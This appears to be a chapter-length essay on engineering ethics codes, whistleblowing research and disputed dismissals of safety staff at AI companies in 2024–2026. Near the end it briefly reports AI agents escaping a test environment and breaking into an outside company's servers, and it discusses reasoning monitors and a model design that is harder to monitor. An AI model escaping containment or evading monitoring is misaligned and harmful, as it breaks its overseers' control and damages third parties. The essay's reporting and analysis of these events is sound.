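None of the four codes appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. NSPE's history of its code, published in 2026, lists no amendment after 2019. The IEEE could not change its code quickly. A proposal must appear in its member publication at least three months before the board of directors considers it, the IEEE's major boards must have a chance to discuss it, and two-thirds of the directors present must approve it.

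NSPE has dealt with AI through its Board of Ethical Review. FL PE Matters (2025), a newsletter for Florida's professional engineers, announced new cases on using AI in engineering practice and on balancing a client's directions against the public welfare. The AI case concerns engineers who use AI tools, not what the people who build them should disclose. The IEEE planned an Ethics Week for 2026 with videos and local events. In Britain, the Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, and ICE (2026) named the rise of AI among the challenges behind the new rules.

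ACM had less need to update its code for AI, because the 2018 version already requires "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. They must also report any issue that might result in major risk to "appropriate parties". These provisions are more specific about AI than anything in the IEEE's code, though ACM wrote them before the present generation of AI models existed.

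### ACM's warning about careless reports

ACM's code is the only one of the four to mention whistleblowing by name. Computing professionals must report any sign that a system could cause harm. When their leaders take no action, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". But the code adds that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", so professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting.

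Most of this was already in ACM's 1992 code. The duty to report then covered dangers that might cause "serious personal or social damage". It now covers harm, which ACM defines as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. ACM's examples include unjustified damage to reputation and unjustified disclosure of information. More situations now call for a report, but the definition also makes it easier to describe a bad report as harmful.

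The warning makes good sense in computing. Publishing a software flaw, unlike publishing a fault in a boiler valve, can help attackers exploit it before the maker fixes it. Publishing the files that prove a privacy violation may expose the private data. A mistaken alarm can also lead people to switch off a system they depend on.

"Misguided" is a more troubling word than "capricious", because a sincere and careful engineer can be misguided. The IEEE's brief in the BART case would have protected such an engineer, but a manager could use the ACM's warning against her. The guideline is also hard to reconcile with the duty to report "any signs" of risk, because someone who waits until she has examined everything may report too late. Roger Boisjoly, for example, still could not quantify the danger after a year's work on the shuttle's seals.

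It would be sensible to require more care before an engineer reports a danger to a newspaper than before she reports it to her manager. If she wrongly tells her manager that a system is unsafe, the manager loses an afternoon, so a sign of danger is reason enough to speak. A wrong report to a newspaper can do much more damage and needs better evidence. ACM's guideline on harm does not draw this distinction. Its confidentiality rule has a similar effect, because it allows evidence of wrongdoing to go only to appropriate authorities, which seems to rule out newspapers for anything confidential. Unlike Richard De George, ACM does not make the duty to report depend on strong evidence that going public will work.

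### Dangers, purposes and inequality

The IEEE and NSPE codes deal mainly with dangers. NSPE encourages sustainable development, and the IEEE wants its members to explain how technology affects society, but neither code requires an engineer to consider whether a product is worth making or who loses from it. Both forbid engineers to discriminate against people, but those rules would not obviously apply to a machine that treats some people worse than others.

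The computing codes go further. Under ACM's code, members should consider whether their work will meet social needs and avoid creating systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people". When harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system. ACM also makes the professional's ethical judgement the final guide on whether to accept an assignment. Under the 1999 code, software engineers should approve software only if they have good grounds to believe it is safe and does not diminish the quality of life. They should also consider how economic disadvantage can keep people from its benefits.

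The 1999 code adds: "The ultimate effect of the work should be to the public good." This is close to the provision on humanity's good that Stephen Unger proposed and the IEEE's board left out in 1974. The IEEE is named on the 1999 code's copyright line, but the code applies only to software engineers. A programmer who objects to a safe and popular gambling machine can now cite words that fit her objection, while an electrical engineer who designs the machine's circuits can cite little except the word "welfare".

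### Customers and society

A code that puts the public good first may not say whose good that is. In *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, Washington and Kuo (2020) examined 15 codes on data science, AI and related subjects. Ten came from associations, including ACM and the IEEE but not NSPE, and five from companies such as Google and Microsoft. A team of seven read and coded the texts, and one author interviewed 30 community organisers about technology and social change.

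Washington and Kuo concluded that the codes assume a single public good, which everyone shares and anyone can recognise. They also found that the codes tend to treat customers as though they were society. Their examples include COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk posed by people the police have arrested. A prison service may buy it to save effort and protect the public. But a low-risk person from a neighbourhood with many arrests, who is also a member of the public, may go to prison because the program misjudges him.

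The evidence about customers is much stronger for companies than for professional societies. The five company codes used "consumer", "customer" and "client" 122 times, or roughly 6 times per thousand words. The ten other codes, which were of similar total length, used them 27 times, or roughly once per thousand words. The company Acxiom used "consumer" more than any other organisation, so its code may account for much of the company figure. Word counts also cannot show that a writer has confused customers with the public. The 1999 code mentions clients often, but it requires engineers to balance the interests of employers, clients and users against the public good, which only makes sense if these can differ.

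The complaint that codes assume a single public good fits the IEEE and NSPE codes well. Both refer to "the public" as one body and give no guidance on products that make some people safer and others less safe. This does little harm when the danger, such as a sticking valve, threatens everyone nearby. Washington and Kuo themselves observe that people broadly agree that buildings should stay up.

The claim that markets secure good outcomes from technology fits ACM's code badly. When the interests of different groups conflict, ACM wants "those less advantaged" to receive more attention and priority. The 1999 code similarly directs engineers to analyse how their decisions will affect "the least empowered". Neither code explains how to identify these people or how much priority to give them, but both start from the fact that interests conflict.

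Samuel Florman would have objected that this is a political choice, and that nobody elected programmers to make it. Washington and Kuo partly agree. They recommend that people who write codes of ethics consider whether a goal belongs to an existing political process, but add that vulnerable people may have no voice in that process. They also point out that some codes seem to address consultants who can turn work down, while many technologists work for organisations that control what they do. Critics of the early engineering codes made much the same complaint. It could also be made about ACM's rule that a professional's own judgement should decide whether she takes an assignment, because an employee who follows the rule may have to give up her job.

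### A legal product that harms strangers

Suppose a company sells route-planning software that saves haulage firms $3 million a year by sending lorries through residential streets near a port. An engineer there finds in the company's data that the extra traffic seriously injures four residents a year. At $200,000 an injury, the figure used earlier for the heaters, the harm comes to $800,000 a year. The routes are legal and the customers are happy. The haulage firms could compensate the residents and still be $2.2 million better off, but nothing requires them to. Rents near the port are low because the people who live there are poor.

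Publicity alone would probably change little, as with the heaters' fumes, so the engineer's best hope is to give the facts to the city, which can close the streets to lorries.

The IEEE's code requires her to disclose the danger promptly. If she tells her manager and he does nothing, she has arguably complied, although she would hardly be holding the residents' safety paramount if she stopped there. The code neither forbids nor requires her to write to the city.

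Under NSPE's code, the engineer should recommend a change. If the company overrules her, she must notify it and any other appropriate authority, presumably the city's traffic department, of the danger to life. One of the code's two confidentiality rules allows this notice because the code requires it, but the other seems to forbid her to explain how the software chooses its routes.

The software engineering code requires her to disclose the danger to people who can act on it. If the company won't act, she must tell the city. Confidentiality does not bind her where it conflicts with the public interest, and she should not approve the next release if it still sends lorries down those streets. The code also forbids her manager, if he leads software engineers, from punishing her for any of this.

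ACM's code requires her to tell the company's leaders, who must then undo or reduce the harm as far as possible. If they refuse, she may need to blow the whistle, after checking that the lorries caused the injuries and that accidents had not risen across the whole city. She could give the data to the city as evidence that the company had broken the code, but probably not to a newspaper. The $2.2 million surplus would not decide the question under the code, because the residents are worse off than the haulage firms and the residents' needs have priority.

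If the lorries only keep the residents awake, NSPE's duty to notify an authority does not arise, because no life is in danger and probably no property. Whether lost sleep endangers the public in the IEEE's sense is debatable. Under the software engineering code, she must still report a social concern to her employer and should not approve software that she thinks diminishes the quality of life. If the lost sleep was significant and unjust, ACM would count it as harm, and the company's leaders would have to reduce it. If they kept the routes and fired her for objecting, she could complain to ACM about any who were members, but ACM could decline to hear the case because her employer had the greater interest in it.

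## Whether codes change what engineers do

The four codes direct the engineer with the lorry data to different people, but they affect what she does only if she takes notice of them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) reported what they believed was the first test of whether the code affects software developers' decisions. They found no effect.

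### An experiment with ACM's code

The participants were 63 third-year students of software engineering and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on ACM's code, showed them a brief version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of a dilemma, and responded to each by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure".

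Seven of the vignettes came from questions about ethics that programmers had posted on an online forum. The other four came from an earlier experiment on business students, which had also found that a code made no difference. Two of the eleven resembled recent scandals. In one scandal, Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. In the other, an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took its code home and then left to work for Uber. The researchers preferred vignettes that had divided people in a pilot study, because people don't need a code when the choice is obvious.

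Students and professionals who saw the code did not differ significantly from those who did not in their answers to any vignette. The researchers also tracked whether students opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page that linked to it. Two students did neither, and excluding them did not change the results. The table shows how many people chose one of the two actions in three of the vignettes.

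| | Students shown the code | Other students | Professionals shown the code | Other professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copy data to a personal drive to work at home | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Action A in an intellectual-property dilemma | 13 of 29 (45%) | 16 of 34 (47%) | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) |

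The 21-point gap among professionals in the last row is the largest in the results, but it may be due to chance. If the code does nothing, eleven independent tests at the usual 5 percent level still have a 43 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. After McNamara and colleagues corrected for this, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The students showed no such gap on the same vignette, which also suggests chance.

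The first row shows that two in five professionals were willing to write software that cheats a test, which is more disturbing than the null result. Yet 100 of the 105 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. The published results label the two actions only A and B, but the counts match the researchers' account of the students only if A meant writing the software.

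None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases may teach developers more than a code does. This is plausible, and would favour teaching engineers about Challenger over giving them a list of principles. But the researchers did not control which students knew about Volkswagen. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or may have recognised the respectable answer.

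### What a single reading can test

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 27 percentage points or more, and few people would expect a few minutes' reading to have an effect that large. The correction for multiple tests made smaller differences even harder to detect.

A much smaller effect could still matter. In the example of the heater with the $5 part, five engineers knew of the defect, and the company was better off repairing it once the chance of disclosure passed 30 percent. If each engineer independently has a 5 percent chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent, so the company leaves the defect alone. If a code raised each engineer's chance to 10 percent, the combined chance would rise to 41 percent, and the company would fit the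 part. An experiment of this size would almost certainly miss a five-point change.

The comparison group had also just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore measured what ACM's text adds to a general reminder to behave well, and such a reminder may have much of the same effect as a code. The code could hardly have improved responses to the Waymo vignette, since 147 of the 168 participants chose to stay late at the office instead of copying the data.

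The vignettes also left out other engineers. On Michael Davis's account, a code works by giving each engineer reason to expect that the others will refuse too, but participants answering a questionnaire alone have no colleagues to rely on. They also didn't risk a job or a promotion by choosing the ethical answer, which should have made it easier for the code to influence them. The null result is therefore still evidence against the view that engineers do wrong mainly because nobody has told them what is right.

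In the university's announcement of the results (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill still called it admirable for ACM to keep its code up to date. He thought the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

### Company codes and enforcement

Research on company codes is older and more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect. A 1996 study of information-systems staff, whose work is closer to engineering, found that codes did little to prevent computer abuse, such as breaking into systems or writing viruses, and that people's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

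Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, favour codes backed by enforcement and management support. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Maryland, found that codes, enforcement and support from top managers all improve ethical decisions and behaviour. *Good apples in good barrels* likewise reports meta-analytic evidence that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, but warns that this evidence comes from a limited number of studies. It also argues that enforcement works better on conscientious people.

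If a code's effect depends on enforcement, the professional societies' codes should have little effect. A company can dismiss an employee who breaks its rules, but the IEEE disciplined one member in 18 years, by Stephen Unger's count.

But this research does not show that engineers would disclose more dangers if companies enforced their codes more strictly. Companies enforce the rules they want people to follow. Dismissing employees for taking bribes or falsifying expenses will probably reduce both, and strictly enforcing a confidentiality rule will probably reduce reports to regulators too. Disclosure is hardest when the employer is hiding the danger, and an employer is unlikely to punish people for helping to hide it.

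### Why engineers who see a problem do not act

McNamara's participants were lead developers in a company where nobody could overrule them, but engineers in real companies usually need someone else's agreement. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about their ethical concerns at work, collecting 115 survey responses and interviewing 21 respondents. The most common concerns were military uses of their work, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

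One interviewee raised concerns on two projects and got very different responses. When he reported a problem in a safety simulation for lifting cranes, several prominent accidents had already made everyone nervous, and the company investigated at once and found a data-entry error. Later, as a consultant, he objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that would wrongly deny some people insurance. He proposed that the software flag properties near a boundary for a further check. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

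The market assumption fits the first case well, because a crane accident would have hurt the company too. In the second case, the people who risked losing their insurance were not paying for the software. Another interviewee said that ethical "wins" at work had really been about marketing.

Concerns about a whole business were the hardest to raise. An engineer at a payday lender thought objecting to its loans amounted to asking the founders to close the company, and said, "It's not really a concern you can raise." Engineering codes mostly deal with hidden defects, which are easier to discuss because a manager can agree to fix a fault without giving up the product.

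Refusal sometimes worked. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered. But when a contractor turned down a job on ethical grounds, the company hired someone else, much as Ann's employer could turn to Ben for a signature. Two others thought their departures had ended projects, in one case because nobody else there could finish the work.

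An engineer's ability to refuse depended heavily on money. Refusing was easier for those who had savings or no children, and one engineer had just received his father's life insurance. Workers on employer-sponsored visas might have to leave the country if they could not quickly find another job.

Only one of the interviewees whom Widder and colleagues quote appealed to a code, and it was the organisation's own. This person used it to argue that senior managers should vet the employers on a job-matching service more carefully or slow the project down. The code offered no protection, however. The same interviewee recalled a director warning, after an ethical complaint, that the aid sector was small and a career in it was "pretty much over".

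Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns to report, so their figures can't show how common such concerns are. The study is better evidence of what happens after an engineer notices a problem.

Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. All of them knew about harms from AI and had concerns, but they could not turn those concerns into different products. The paper calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and blames five mechanisms:

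- Responsibility fragments. Engineers who work far from the end users leave the harm to someone else in the chain.
- Tools and checklists take the place of ethical judgement.
- Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down engineers' motivation over the years.
- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make.

Earlier interviews support the first of these. Widder and Nafus (2022) spoke to 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that they often did not regard the questions in ethical guidelines as theirs to answer. Modern AI systems combine software modules made by many people, so each engineer can reasonably think that the danger arises before or after her own part. The public-safety clause is harder to divide in this way, but it can guide an engineer only if she sees the finished system as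 partly hers.

Vlasceanu and Collins conclude that more ethics training will not solve the problem. This is slightly at odds with their fifth mechanism, a lack of training, though they would rather bring people from other disciplines into the team than turn engineers into ethicists. Their argument about incentives is more persuasive. In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), Alessia Vlasceanu describes workplaces where raising a concern harms people professionally. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that when managers repeatedly dismiss or redirect ethical observations, silence becomes a rational response. Holger Hjortsvang's five memos about the BART train controls are an old example of how an organisation teaches engineers that speaking up is not worthwhile.

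The claim that engineers in general already know and care about the effects of their work is harder to accept. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley for *A New Digital Divide?* and found that most recognised their products' power over civil liberties and political debate, but often faced pressure from their superiors. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on what appears to be the same survey, of 421 developers. More than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74 percent would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool that monitors citizens.

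Some of that 74 percent may think a security tool is justified, and others may expect to lose their jobs if they refuse. Fear of losing a job does not explain the answers of McNamara's professionals, two in five of whom would have written test-evading software when nothing was at stake. People who agree to a long interview about AI ethics are probably more troubled by the subject than their colleagues. Powerlessness may explain why worried engineers stay silent, but many others do not seem worried. For them, a code could still do what Judith Lichtenberg hoped, by describing an ordinary task as something an engineer should not do.

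### Thirty whistleblowers

Engineers who report wrongdoing are easier to find than those who keep quiet. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with fraud and safety violations the most common wrongdoing. Some facts were missing, so many of the results are ranges, with unclear cases counted as "no" for the lower figure and "yes" for the upper.

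| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | 87% or more |
| Grudge among the motives | 33% or more |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost the job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to career prospects | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it outside. Richard De George recommended reporting inside before going outside, and the BART engineers and Virginia Edgerton at least began to follow that order. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers were discouraged by doubt that anyone would act, and at least 43 percent by fear of retaliation.

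Davis's complicity account does not fit these cases especially well, because at most a third of the people had taken part in the wrongdoing. Davis could reply that he means contributing in a broader sense, in which an honest engineer's drawings can contribute to a fraud she knows nothing about. Even so, most of the sample seem to have been trying more to stop a wrong than to end their own part in it.

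The 87 percent figure should also be treated with caution because whistleblowers have an interest in presenting their motives as moral, and so do sympathetic journalists. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what each person stood to gain. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law entitled them to a share of any money recovered. But moral motives cannot explain why the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases spoke up unless the colleagues who stayed silent lacked them. The interviews with software engineers suggest that many people who stay silent have moral objections too.

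The sample also contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and employers retaliate against 200 of them. If newspapers make 6 percent of the punished employees famous but only 1 percent of the others, there will be 12 famous cases with retaliation and 8 without. A researcher who studied the famous cases would find retaliation in 60 percent of them, three times the true rate. The sample could also understate retaliation, because an employer who retaliates early enough may stop a report from succeeding.

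Beri and Baker recognise these problems and suspect that the figure for anonymity is much too low, because a named hero makes a better news story. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alone received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, which suggests how many reports never become famous. The 30 cases are good evidence that retaliation can be severe, since at least four people received death threats, but they are a poor guide to an ordinary engineer's chances.

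The dataset also cannot show whether codes matter, because Beri and Baker did not record professional codes as a motive. An engineer who reported a danger because her profession expected it would presumably count as morally motivated. Their recommendations focus on money, protection from retaliation, anonymity and advice, which codes have mostly failed to provide. One proposal, a body to help people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, resembles the hotline that the IEEE closed after a year.

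### The comparison with medicine

People who hope that principles will govern AI often point to medicine, where doctors learn to respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 statements of AI ethics, many of which contained similar ideas. Mittelstadt argued that they would achieve much less than medicine's principles because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

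The first is a common aim. Doctors share the goal of helping the patient, even when they disagree about treatment, and the law and professional rules give them a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent to the patient, since the company, the customer and the people the system is used to assess may want different things. The developer's employer also owes its duties mainly to shareholders.

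Medicine has a long professional history. Scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to new rules on research. AI developers, by contrast, come from many fields and may never see the people their work harms. Mittelstadt described the IEEE and ACM codes as short and theoretical, with little specific advice.

The remaining two differences are that medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Two developers can both promise "fairness" and build systems that treat people in opposite ways, because the word doesn't specify who should be treated equally or in what respect. Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing and detailed precedents for handling such disagreements. Without such institutions, each developer interprets the principle alone or follows her employer's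 interpretation.

Mittelstadt's argument is stronger against vague statements of AI principles than against engineering codes. "Be fair" gives an engineer little guidance, but the 1999 software engineering code requires her to report a danger to someone who can deal with it. Engineers also had a history of disasters and reforms long before AI. The comparison with medicine also makes medicine look better than it is. Grace Pierce, a licensed doctor bound by the Hippocratic oath, lost her case after refusing to test a drug.

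But his account of medicine also contains the best reply to the vignette experiment. Doctors rarely cite the four principles when choosing a treatment. The principles influence them indirectly, through training, hospital policies and a shared vocabulary for describing what has gone wrong. If McNamara and colleagues had shown the principles to half of a group of doctors, they might well have found no effect either, and nobody would conclude that medical ethics makes no difference to medicine.

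A code of engineering ethics can work in the same indirect way. A teacher can use it to prepare students for a manager like Jerald Mason, who asked an engineer to put on his management hat. A worried engineer can use it to explain to colleagues why a schedule is also a safety decision. Years later, a court can use it as a Colorado court used an accountancy rule when it let Diana Mariani take her dismissal to trial. A questionnaire given an hour after someone first read the code would not detect any of these effects.

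The reply explains how codes could matter, but there is much less evidence that they do. The best-documented route is through the courts, but it helps few engineers because most have no state rule like Mariani's to cite. There is even less evidence that codes work through training. A better test than another set of vignettes would follow engineers through their careers and compare those whose employers, schools or states took a code seriously with those whose did not. Such a study would take decades, and engineers with more to hide would be less likely to answer.

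## Disclosure and dismissal at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger whistleblower law, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After adjusting for inflation, that is more than four times what the three BART engineers together reportedly received.

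The news site Vox reported the terms in May, including a ban on mentioning that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed to find a clause in its paperwork allowing it to do so. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

This is good evidence for one part of the market assumption. OpenAI competes for scarce researchers, and bad publicity led it to change its contracts within days, without a court order. But reputation had no effect until somebody disclosed the terms, and the terms discouraged disclosure.

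Suppose ten former employees know of a danger, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one does so is 65 percent. If the threat of losing their equity cuts each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance that at least one discloses it falls below 10 percent. The company in the heater example fitted the $5 part only if the chance of disclosure exceeded 30 percent, so an agreement like OpenAI's could have made it cheaper not to fix the defect.

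### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

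The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have few obligations to share it, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks were legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

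1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. To give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns about risk in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
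4. Not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. This is roughly the order Richard De George recommended, but he also required strong evidence that going public would work. The signatories addressed their requests to employers. Nobody in 2024 appealed to a professional society, although the BART engineers' supporters had taken their requests to the IEEE.

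Platformer complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The complaint is fair, since a reader could not tell from the letter how large the dangers were. The lack of detail is partly explained by confidentiality agreements. OpenAI had released people from their promises not to criticise it, but not from their promises to keep its secrets, so they were not free to support their criticism with confidential examples.

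### When the leak is the danger

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the letter as soon as it appeared. He favoured some protection for whistleblowers, but thought the fourth request would in effect let safety staff publish confidential information whenever they judged it right. He argued that information from a frontier AI company can be dangerous in itself.

Test data on a faulty boiler valve will not help anyone build a more dangerous boiler, but an account of how a company trained its best model might help a rival or a hostile government build one with fewer safeguards. The company cannot take that information back. Achiam also expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if they thought the researchers might denounce a launch afterwards. The same argument supported the confidentiality rules in the early engineering codes.

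The objection is strong against publication but much weaker against the letter's second request, because a regulator, or an independent body with proper security, can examine technical details without publishing them. Many useful warnings also contain nothing that a rival could copy. For example, an employee who reports that her company skipped a safety test reveals very little about how the model works. The problem is harder when the design itself is the evidence of danger.

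### Disputed dismissals before October 2026

OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers in April 2024 for alleged leaks. The Decoder, relaying a report in The Information, named them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman.

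In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shown to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. He had earlier sent board members a memo about weak security, which he said had annoyed managers. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that the details of the dismissal came from Aschenbrenner himself. Both sides seem to have agreed that he shared something, but they disagreed about whether it was a leak or ordinary consultation.

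In February 2026 the radio station KFGO, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive who opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety, and was fired in January, within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

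No public evidence settles which account is right. The timing supports hers only weakly, because an executive who argues about launches will often have argued about one shortly before being dismissed, whatever the reason. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company could receive a genuine complaint about someone and pursue it harder because she was inconvenient. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and this holds whichever side is telling the truth.

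Her objection also differs from a report of a hidden defect, because adults who want erotica from a chatbot know what they are getting. In that respect the product resembles the safe and popular gambling machine. Her concern about children is different, since the company does not mean to serve them and they cannot be expected to protect themselves. An engineering code supports that concern much more firmly than it supports her objection to erotica for adults.

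KFGO noted that, in the same week as the report about the executive, an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's plans to put ads in ChatGPT and wrote in the New York Times that the ads had "a potential for manipulating users". Milton Friedman would not have objected to her resignation, because she followed her conscience at her own expense.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

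On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both researchers, had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI told reporters that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not specify any (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

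Campaigners had made up their minds by that evening. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted one who complained that Altman was calling for slower AI development while "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". The campaigner was speaking as an advocate, a week before the researchers published their own account.

That account was a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside the mandates of their jobs and described the explanations they had heard. Each gave more detail on social media. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers, quotes Balesni on what he was told.

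| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was seeking an agreement between companies, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
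| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni's agreement concerned the monitoring of AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that such checks work. Korbak had been trying to find out why monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra series.

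On 1 September The Information had published an article about a supposed new design that would make models harder to monitor. The three denied being its source and pointed out that the article had undermined their own attempt to get companies to limit such designs. That is a plausible reason to believe them, but someone who misjudged the article's effect could still have been the source.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). The company also said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it gave no more specific reasons, so outsiders had no way to assess any further breach.

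### METR and the Signal chats

OpenAI's silence about METR and Korbak's account of his dismissal conflict less than they seem to. Korbak said the company objected to the *way* he communicated with METR, and told him so only verbally. OpenAI could have wanted METR to investigate and still have thought Korbak shared too much or used the wrong channel. Whether that would justify dismissal depends on how clear the rules were. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" because the investigation had no precedent, and they asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If no clear rule existed, a warning would have been a more reasonable response to a first mistake.

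Reports later in October focused on a different contact, Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with him. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that the three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs.

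Disappearing messages are poor evidence of a leak. A leaker would use them, but so do many people who care about privacy, and a researcher who discusses sensitive subjects has a security reason not to keep every conversation on a phone. Using them has still hurt the researchers, because the deleted messages might have shown that the chats were innocent. Stephen Unger advised engineers in 1983 to save their records, and this case shows why, though he was not writing for people whose records a foreign intelligence service might want to steal.

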